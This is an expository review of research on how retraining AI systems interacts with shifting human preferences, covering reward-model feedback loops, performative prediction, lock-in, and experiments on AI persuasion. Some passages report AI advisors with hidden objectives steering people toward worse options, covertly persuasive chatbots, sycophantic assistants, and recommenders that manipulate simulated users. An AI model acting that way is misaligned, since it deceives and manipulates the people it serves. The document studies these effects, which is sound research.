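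Suppose, for example, that people value a response of y hundred words at 4y − y², so the ideal length is 200 words. The reward model is too simple to represent an ideal length and learns only a fixed value w per hundred words. After training on responses of length y, it sets w = 4 − y, which gives the correct total for that length. The developer then adjusts the length in small steps to increase wy − 0.05y², retraining the reward model after each step. The 0.05y² term stands in for the usual penalty on drifting from the original model.

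At 200 words, w is still 2, so the reward model scores longer responses higher. Responses keep getting longer until they reach about 364 words, where people value a response at only 1.3 instead of 4. The reward model rates each length correctly once the language model reaches it, but is wrong about whether longer or shorter responses would be better.

The developer's calculation treats w as fixed, so the apparent gain from extra length is w − 0.1y, or 4 − 1.1y. But longer responses also lower w at the next retraining, which reduces the total reward at a rate of y. Including this effect changes the gain to 4 − 2.1y, which reaches zero at about 190 words, where people value a response at 3.99. Gauthier and colleagues call this effect the parameter-steering term and use "alignment collapse" for the failure that results from ignoring it. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader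 moves first and takes account of how a follower will respond. The language model's optimiser is the leader and the reward model is the follower.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the missing term to the training objective. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large models, so they use an approximation that lowers scores the reward model currently sets too high and raises those it sets too low. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 8 to a response worth 5, and correctly gives a score of 7 to another. Standard training favours the first. If the correction removes half of each error, the scores become 6.5 and 7, and training favours the second.

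This version requires knowing the true value of responses, which developers don't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a "lookahead" version that compares ratings from the two most recent reward models. If a response's rating fell after the latest retraining, the method treats it as still overrated. Both versions correct only the reward model's errors about the labels, so neither will detect when annotators consistently misjudge some responses.

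In a test with a small neural network as the reward model and a known true utility, standard training moved towards the best output and then drifted away. The foresighted method, which had access to the true utility in this test, reached the best output. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, as in the length example, and a larger reward model could substantially improve standard training.

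Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds, with a frozen copy of a similar model standing in for human annotators. Another language model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the stand-in's preferences beat standard training 63 per cent of the time. Some of that advantage may come from the extra information, since standard training did not consult the stand-in when choosing responses. The lookahead version, which also lacked this access, won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 55 per cent without ties. That result is only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.029) and would not be significant in a two-sided test.

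The corrected models gave somewhat better answers in the comparisons, but this does not show that the standard model had collapsed. Showing collapse would require evidence that the standard model's answers got worse over the rounds. The theory also assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to its data, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge is not generally true of large neural networks.

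## Repeated retraining when the model changes its users

A model that people use can change the data its developer collects next. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts, and study what happens when developers respond by retraining.

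In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea to economists who asked whether a published forecast can still come true if people react to it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. For example, if a candidate's vote share is 40 per cent plus a fifth of whatever share a pollster announces, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

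### Stable models and good models

Let D(θ) be the data people produce after a developer releases model θ. The model θ is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on D(θ), so retraining on D(θ) returns θ. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ would have a lower expected loss on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ). Retraining is a search for a stable model, because the developer sees only the data from the current release.

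Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one. Their example can be applied to a streaming service that can tilt its recommendations anywhere from −1 (all dramas) to 1 (all comedies). With tilt t and viewers' taste z, the service scores tz − t²/2, so matching taste raises its score and lopsided recommendations lower it. Viewers' taste settles at 0.8 of the tilt they are shown.

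At a tilt of 1, taste is 0.8 and the score is 0.3. For viewers with that taste, a tilt of 0.8 looks slightly better, with a score of 0.32, so the service retrains and adopts it. Taste then falls to 0.64 and the score to 0.19. Each later round also looks like an improvement but lowers the score once tastes adjust, until the tilt reaches 0 and the score is 0, the lowest possible. The service then has no reason to change the tilt, since viewers have no taste for either extreme.

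Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's response is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. In this example, the response must be below 1. But the stable point is the worst policy whenever the response is above ½, so retraining converges to the worst policy when the response is between ½ and 1.

An optimal model needn't be good for people either. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as a click, for two groups of people. Suppose that the first group would click 70 per cent of the time without influence, and that the prediction shifts the true rate by a fifth of the difference between the prediction and 50 per cent. The stable model predicts 75 per cent, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, although the true rate is then only 77. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183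 against 0.188) because exaggerating makes people more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who escapes a bad stable point by minimising loss directly therefore gains the same incentive to influence people that Carroll and colleagues found in the real-time objective.

### A signal the model does not affect

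Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about ordinary retraining. He assumes that part of each outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a video's watch time is 0.1 times its quality plus 0.9 times its predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. One video has quality 2 and prediction 1, and another has quality 1 and prediction 5. Each retraining closes a tenth of the gap between a video's prediction and its quality, so the better video's prediction overtakes the worse one's after 16 rounds.

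If the influence of the prediction is above 1, predictions grow without limit. Hardt prevents this by adding a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. With a strong enough penalty, the retrained model again ranks videos by quality, though its predictions may be far too small.

The ranking is safe only if the platform influences all videos equally. If the influence is 0.5 for the better video and 0.9 for the worse one, their predictions settle at 0.4 and 1, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the predictions then need not be proportional to quality. In this example, a modest penalty would restore the right order.

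A harder problem is that "quality" may depend on tastes the platform has shaped. The basic theory of performative prediction can't represent a gradual change of taste, because it assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before.

### When users come to like what they see

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add changing tastes to the retraining loop studied by Ferbach and colleagues. Each output x has a unit-length feature vector φ(x), and a vector w represents how much users like each feature. The output's reward is the inner product ⟨w, φ(x)⟩. Users pick from pools of outputs as before, but a number τ sets how strongly their choices favour higher rewards. At τ = 5, if the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, users pick the better one over 99 per cent of the time.

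The model and the users then change in turn:

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × H(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × wₜ + β × (average features of the new model's outputs)

Here H is the curation operator, which now depends on the current w. The developer chooses η, the share of training data that users picked from the model's outputs, and p_ref, the mix of outside "reference" data that makes up the rest. The rate β sets how fast users come to like what they see.

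Suppose a model trained only on users' picks (η = 1) starts by producing pictures of birds 70 per cent of the time and cats otherwise. Users give birds a weight of 0.4 and cats 0.6, with τ = 1 and very large pools. If their tastes were fixed, cats would have a majority after five rounds and would eventually replace birds. If instead β = ½, birds fall to 66 per cent after one round, but users have seen so many of them that the weights are now 0.53 for birds and 0.47 for cats. From then on both the model and its users move towards birds, which make up 95 per cent of the pictures after seven rounds, and the users end up content with a model that mostly produces what they originally liked less.

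Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every output has an equilibrium in which the model produces nothing else and users' tastes match it exactly. They also prove that if the model and its users start close enough to one of these equilibria, and no other output has the same features, that output takes over completely, which they call "winner lock-in". However, the proof requires the winner to start with more than 87.5 per cent of the model's output, even when outputs share no features, as with the birds and cats. The birds start with 70 per cent, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although they still win.

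### The image experiments

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on the ten classes in CIFAR-10. In each round, the model generated 10,000 pictures, a simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on a set of 5,000 pictures. The users' tastes were a vector of ten numbers, one per class, with τ = 5 and β = 0.01.

Without reference data, a simulated user who initially liked only aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes in the model's output from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. A user who initially liked only cats drove the model towards cats instead. When reference data, spread evenly over the ten classes, made up 90 per cent of each training set, every class stayed near 10 per cent for both users.

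These runs are good evidence of lock-in, but they show little about the effect of changing tastes. With β = 0.01, the original taste still makes up 82 per cent of the current one after 20 rounds, so a user with fixed tastes would have produced much the same result. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The user's taste first spread out towards the mixed pictures on display, which weakened the selection. It swung back only as aeroplanes became common.

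The speed also differs from the theory. With very large pools, the formula predicts 94 per cent aeroplanes after a single round. The shift may have been slower in practice because only about 1,000 of the first 10,000 pictures were aeroplanes, too few to fill most of a selection of 5,000.

Lock-in also occurred with other models. A second kind of image generator was producing about 59 per cent aeroplanes after ten rounds, with almost no difference between three runs. GPT-2, retrained on news stories for a simulated user who liked sport, produced over 90 per cent sports stories after ten rounds.

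### How much reference data is enough

With enough reference data, Wei and colleagues prove, there is only one equilibrium, and the model and its users reach it from any starting point. A sufficient condition is

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

L_p and L_w are upper limits on how strongly a change in the model's outputs or in users' tastes can affect the next model. They grow extremely fast as users choose more sharply. The second column below gives the largest share of users' picks that the theorem allows. The third gives the true limit, calculated directly as 1 ÷ (1 + τ/2), in the simple case of birds and cats, with very large pools and reference data split evenly between the two.

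| Sharpness of choice (τ) | Limit in the theorem | True limit for birds and cats |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 in 6 | Nearly all |
| 1 | 1 in 357 | 2 in 3 |
| 5 | 1 in 10.7 billion | 2 in 7 |

The theorem therefore requires at least five-sixths reference data even when users are almost indifferent. At the sharpness used in the experiments, it would not cover a training set of 5,000 that contained even one picture picked by users. The stable runs, in which a tenth of the data came from users' picks, are far outside the guarantee, but they are consistent with the simple case, where picks could make up two-sevenths of the data.

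The limits are so strict because the proof covers the worst possible response at every step. Hardt proves a much looser condition for language models that retrain on a mixture of real text and their own unselected output. Any constant share of real text is enough for the model to approach the real distribution. With 10 per cent real text in each training set, the model's distance from that distribution falls to a tenth in 22 rounds. Keeping all the old data makes this far slower. If the initial dataset is as large as one round's additions, and a tenth of each addition is real, the same improvement takes about 15 billion rounds.

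Adding too little reference data can preserve every output without removing lock-in. For birds and cats at τ = 5, if half of each training set is reference data, there are two lasting outcomes, one with 73 per cent birds and the other with 73 per cent cats. The starting point determines which occurs. A developer who checked only that both kinds survived would miss the lock-in.

### Choosing the reference data

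Since reference data can determine the equilibrium, a developer can use them to protect particular outputs. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent or more each, at the lowest cost. They assumed that a reference picture of an aeroplane or car costs 1, while one from a protected class costs between 25 and 30. Their method tries different values of η and, for each value, uses linear programming to find the cheapest mixture that meets the minimums.

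| Reference data | Share of users' picks | Cost per round | Lowest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 50% | 41,000 | Ships, 5.9% |
| Even mixture | 20% | 65,600 | Ships, 9.7% |
| Designed mixture | 67% | 44,043 | Frogs, 8.4% |

The designed mixture and one of the even mixtures both met the target, and the designed mixture cost about a third less. But Wei and colleagues tried only two even mixtures. If the share of ships changes steadily between those two, an even mixture costing about 55,000 would also have met the target, and the saving would be closer to a fifth.

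The method works because the designed reference data contain about 24 per cent of each protected class and make up a third of the training set. Frogs from the reference data therefore make up about 8 per cent of every training set, whatever users pick. If the model reproduces its training data accurately, this protection holds even when the theorem about a single equilibrium doesn't apply. But the model can fail to do so. In a test with GPT-2, world news made up 14 per cent of the output with the designed data, more than the 12 per cent with two even mixtures but below the 15 per cent target. The designed data cost 26,250, against 19,688 for the more expensive of the even mixtures.

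The rest of the designed image data consisted of cars, with no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so the theory predicts that these four classes would eventually disappear for a user who prefers aeroplanes. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is neutral about which attributes it preserves and that someone could use it to filter out content. They call for transparency about which attributes are chosen.

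Whoever chooses the reference data therefore largely chooses the equilibrium, and the more reference data there are, the less users' preferences count. In the runs with 90 per cent reference data, even a user who always picked aeroplanes could have raised the share of aeroplanes only from 10 to 19 per cent. The model had the same equilibrium for users who loved aeroplanes and users who loved cats because it gave neither much of what they wanted. Falahati and colleagues would count this as independence of the starting distribution, but a group might not want that independence if it makes their preferences count for so little.

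Wei and colleagues' main model also can't show how the outcome affects a minority, because a single vector stands for all users. If half of them love birds and half love cats, the average user is indifferent. The researchers suggest giving each group its own vector and ask whether the groups' tastes would stay different. Under the model's formula, if all groups see the same outputs and adapt at the same rate, each round multiplies the difference between any two groups by 1 − β, so it eventually vanishes. At β = 0.01, it halves every 69 rounds. In the loops with fixed preferences, picks from groups with opposing tastes could preserve variety, but if the groups' tastes converge, this effect is only temporary.

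### Personal assistants in a changing society

In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, the danger is instead that personal assistants hold people to their past values. The simulation follows 1,000 people over 10,000 steps. Each person's values are a list of 60 numbers, 40 for society-wide matters and 20 for local ones. At any time, one set of values is best for the current conditions, and people do worse the further their own values are from it. The best set drifts by 0.002 per step, and in some runs it also jumps.

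In this model, "alignment strength" (α) is how strongly an assistant pulls its user towards its record of the user's values. It does not measure the record's accuracy, which depends on λ, the rate at which the assistant updates the record.

In the simulations, stronger alignment left people further from the best values and worse off. If conditions move steadily in one direction at speed v, and people learn from them at rate ℓ, a user's eventual distance from the best values is

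v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × ℓ)

The table applies the equations to the default learning rate of 0.05. The last column shows how long a user takes to close half the gap after a sudden jump.

| Alignment strength (α) | Assistant's update rate (λ) | Distance under steady drift | Steps to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 27 |

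An assistant that learns quickly undoes most of the harm caused by a strong pull. In the simulations, recovery took longest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

Users may not notice that they are falling behind. Under steady drift, the distance between a user and the assistant's record is v ÷ λ, which doesn't depend on α. In the third row of the table, the user is 0.24 from the best values, but the assistant's record is only 0.02 from the user. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches them, so this user would still rely on it more than 99 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophantic assistants that hide the mismatch make it harder to escape.

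After an extreme jump, users with α = 0.5 were still far from the best values when the simulation ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that their basic model always settles once conditions stop changing, and that users reach the best values if those are the same for everyone. "Lock-in" here means a long delay, whereas in Wei and colleagues' model the losing outputs never return.

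The delay can slow social change if conditions respond to what people value. Suppose institutions move towards people's average values as fast as people learn from conditions. Compared with the speed that outside forces alone would produce, society changes half as fast without assistants, and a seventh as fast with assistants when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in a constant alignment strength makes people worse off. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the assistant's record is always further behind the drift than its user, and that keeping up with the drift is always good. Tomašev and colleagues admit that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights, against which an attachment to older values might protect people.

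The same assumption limits their remedy, which is to weaken the assistant's influence and speed up its learning whenever the user is far from the best values. Measuring this distance requires already knowing what the user ought to value. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs.

In an extension of the model, developers train every assistant partly on one fixed set of values, such as a written constitution. This works much like reference data. Suppose conditions favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another, and the groups have no contact. If α = 0.1 and assistants give equal weight to their user and to a neutral constitution at 0, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. This halves the gap between them and leaves both worse suited to their own conditions.

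## Measuring how decisions and AI systems change preferences

The planners and developers in all these models know how preferences respond to decisions. In practice someone has to estimate this from votes, surveys or clicks, and very different transition models can produce the same totals. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 residents favour weekend street closures in every monthly poll. Perhaps nobody ever changes their mind, or perhaps each month a fifth of supporters turn against the closures and 30 per cent of opponents start to favour them, so that 12 people move each way. In the first case the same 40 people lose every vote, and a rule that compensates past losers has many losses to make up for. In the second, someone who opposes the closures in January has only about a 2 per cent chance of opposing them in every poll that year.

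### Telling transition models apart

The council could question the same residents every month, but people also give careless answers. If 64 per cent have a fixed preference for the closures and everyone gives the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time, each poll still shows 60 per cent support. About 24 per cent of answers then differ from one month to the next, exactly as they do when opinions really change. A third poll separates the two explanations, because real changes accumulate and careless errors don't:

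| Explanation | Support in each poll | Answers that differ after one month | Answers that differ after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Opinions change | 60% | 24% | 36% |
| Careless answers | 60% | 24% | 24% |

Following the same people also guards against mistaking a change in who responds for a change in preferences. If 20 of the 40 opponents move away, support rises to 75 per cent although nobody has changed their mind.

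None of this shows how the closures affected opinion. If the street closes every weekend, a rise in support could come from the closures or from something else, such as the price of petrol. To separate these effects, the council would need to close some streets and leave others open, preferably at random. If it closed streets where opinion was already changing, it would credit the closures with a change that would have happened anyway. Residents may also answer tactically to influence the decision, and one remedy is to ask some of them in a survey that has no effect on it.

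It is harder to separate a change in preferences from a change in beliefs. A resident might come to support the closures because she has learned that the shops didn't lose trade. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) describes a restriction that helps in principle. If someone is only learning about a fixed taste, and reasons correctly, her best forecast of how much she will value something next month is how much she values it now. A shift she could have predicted is therefore a sign that her taste is changing. But the council can't apply this test to the town's average opinion, because if residents all overestimated the damage to shops, the council could predict their growing support even though they couldn't predict it themselves.

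Experiments can vary the information instead. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence. This suggests that the conversations mostly changed beliefs. A transition model for rankings would record such a change the same way as a change of taste, although new evidence might reverse only the change in belief.

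### Recommendation systems

Clicks cost less to collect than survey answers, but a developer can infer preferences from them only by assuming how people choose. Suppose a user used to pick comedies over dramas 73 per cent of the time and now picks them 88 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, her preference for comedies may have doubled in strength, or it may be unchanged while her choices have become twice as sensitive to it.

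*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses records of what a system showed users and what they picked to estimate how their preferences change. A neural network predicts a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed model of choice turns those preferences into a predicted click. The researchers train the network so that the predicted clicks match the real ones. They can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender.

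They tested this on 10,000 ten-step histories of simulated users whose true preferences they knew. To judge each recommender, they added up three scores for the items users chose. The first uses the preferences users had at the time, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The third set of preferences is meant to approximate natural change, though random recommendations also influence what users prefer.

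| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans far ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans far ahead, trained on the sum | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The last recommender was trained to maximize the sum, so its good result there is expected. In a more informative test, the researchers checked whether the learned model could replace the true one by training two far-sighted recommenders entirely on users simulated with the learned model. The true sums were 15.5 for the recommender trained on the sum and 3.4 for the other. The learned model's estimates were 15.2 and 7.2, which rank the two correctly but overstate the worse one's sum by a factor of about two. Predictions of preferences also remained accurate when the assumed choice model was somewhat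 wrong, and poor predictions of clicks were a sign of the error.

But the artificial users followed a theory in which people drift towards convenient tastes, and Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation to reward manipulating these users. They acknowledge that real users are probably more complicated and might require much more data, and more varied data.

Measuring a taste can also change it. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, users' tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, in proportion to the strength of the reaction. Suppose a user would rate comedies at 0.6 and dramas at 0.8. Watching a comedy multiplies the comedy part of her taste by, say, 1.1, and the model then rescales the whole taste to its original length. If a service shows her a comedy and then a drama, she rates them 0.60 and 0.77. In the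 opposite order, she rates the drama 0.80 and the comedy 0.56. A service that knew the multiplier could correct for the effect of order. If the model is right, the service could find the multiplier by showing her a second comedy right after the first, which she would rate 0.64.

If a service showed her only comedies, her ratings would climb to 0.98 after 20 of them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that maximising ratings is almost trivial in this model, because the service can keep repeating any item the user likes at first. They therefore study how to make recommendations without changing the user's taste. In this example, one comedy followed by one drama returns her taste exactly to where it started, although she prefers dramas. Their method finds such mixtures for larger catalogues, but it relies on a response rule that they assume rather than estimate from users.

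### Experiments on real users

Experiments that assign people to different AI systems avoid many of these assumptions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant configured to favour one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant influenced what people wrote. It also influenced their answers to a survey afterwards. The survey result matters more for retraining, since people could accept a suggested sentence without agreeing with it. But the survey came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the change lasts.

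The largest persuasion studies of 2026 measured conversations that were openly about a political issue. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers, largely because they supplied more information faster.

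In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

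The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, while the open conversation was entirely about it, so this doesn't mean that covert arguments are weaker word for word. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into conversations about a single subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies.

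The size of the effect also depends on the scale used to measure it. In an election study described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale. That can't be compared directly with 21 points on a yes-or-no question. Persuasiveness also varies between AI systems. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found clear differences, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer who measures how one version of a model changes its users' preferences may have to measure again for the next version.

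Users' approval is a poor substitute for such measurements. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people AI advisors, some of which had a hidden objective of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the advisors with hidden objectives moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet over three-quarters of their users called them helpful. Some of the worse options were products that didn't exist, so part of the shift must have come from false beliefs.

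There is little evidence on how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects on moral judgments after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but an AI instructed to strengthen those views did not strengthen them. A model whose states are rankings cannot represent a loss of confidence that leaves the ranking unchanged.

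### How fast users might change

Wei and colleagues assumed values of 0.01 and 0.3 per round for β, the rate at which users in their retraining loop come to like what a model shows them, but did not estimate it from people. These results allow a rough check, assuming that a developer retrains every eight weeks and that tastes for a model's outputs respond as political opinions did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If everyone began on the side the chatbot opposed, a shift of 1 percentage point would close about a hundredth of the gap, giving a β of 0.01. The open conversation gives 0.21, still below 0.3, and only if every user has such a conversation in every round and the effect lasts until the next.

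The difference changes the outcome in the example of birds and cats, where a model starts with 70 per cent birds and its users slightly prefer cats. Birds take over if β is about 0.1 or more; otherwise cats do. Cats would therefore win at the covert chatbot's rate, much as they do when tastes are fixed, while birds would win at the open conversation's rate. If half the effect of each conversation wore off before the next round, the result would be too close to predict.

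β also depends on how long a round lasts. If the developer retrained every week, a shift of 1 point in eight weeks would mean a β of about 0.001, and 20 rounds would replace 2.5 per cent of the original taste, compared with 18 per cent in Wei and colleagues' main experiments. If it retrained once a year and the covert effect kept accumulating, β would be about 0.06.

The estimate of 1 point is uncertain. With three groups of similar size, a simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would have a margin of error of about 4 points, though accounting for people's earlier views would reduce it. Tastes in pictures or styles of answer may also change faster than opinions on economic policy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing an emotional experience with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person next time. Because people made that choice immediately,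 the researchers suspected it might reflect only the recent experience, so they ran a month-long randomised study with OpenAI to look for lasting change.

### Acting on partial knowledge

That study shows that a developer can run long experiments on people's preferences. Comparison groups are the best-tested way to avoid attributing a change in preferences to the wrong cause. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, people in every group felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on. Without the comparison groups, researchers might have attributed the whole change to personalisation.

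A developer could similarly withhold a new model from a random group of users. Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point with 80 per cent probability would take about 39,000 people in each group, or about 14,000 if the same people had also been surveyed earlier and their earlier and later answers were strongly correlated (0.8). A company with millions of users could manage this. But people without the new model still talk to those who have it and read text it has produced. If this shifts their preferences half as much as having the model would, the comparison will detect only half of the model's effect.

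Dated feedback would help developers separate the possible causes of a change in people's judgments. Each judgment would need a date, the version of the model the person had been using, and a code linking it to that person's other judgments. The developer could ask people to judge some of the same old responses again before every retraining. This proposed method would require the wording of the questions to stay the same. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which followed people for three weeks, shows the problem with changing the wording. Its first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general and later ones asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the researchers left the first answer out of one of their main analyses.

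Even good data may leave several transition models standing, but a planner doesn't always need to choose between them. In the first street example, at a discount factor of 0.9, closing the street against residents' wishes is better than leaving it open whenever the chance that opinion turns each month is above one in nine, so the council doesn't need to know that chance exactly. If the evidence fits chances on both sides of that line, the council could close the street for up to three months and reopen it if opinion hadn't turned:

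| Chance that opinion turns each month | Leave open | Close until opinion turns | Three-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 10 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| 30% | 10 | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 16.4 | 15.8 |

The trial is never the best of the three plans, but it avoids the worst losses and keeps most of the gains. Comparing retraining policies across several estimated transition models is still only a proposal, though Carroll and colleagues took a small step toward it by testing a faulty choice model on simulated users.

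A trial limits the damage only if the council can undo it. A developer can restore an old model, but its users may have changed in the meantime. Some evidence suggests that they can change back. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 3,996 Americans, that an AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories and that later corrections reversed the increase. These experiments tested beliefs, which facts can correct, and there is no equivalent correction for an acquired taste. To limit irreversible changes, a developer could release each new model to a small group first, keep the original training data, and wait for a second round of answers from that group before retraining on its choices.
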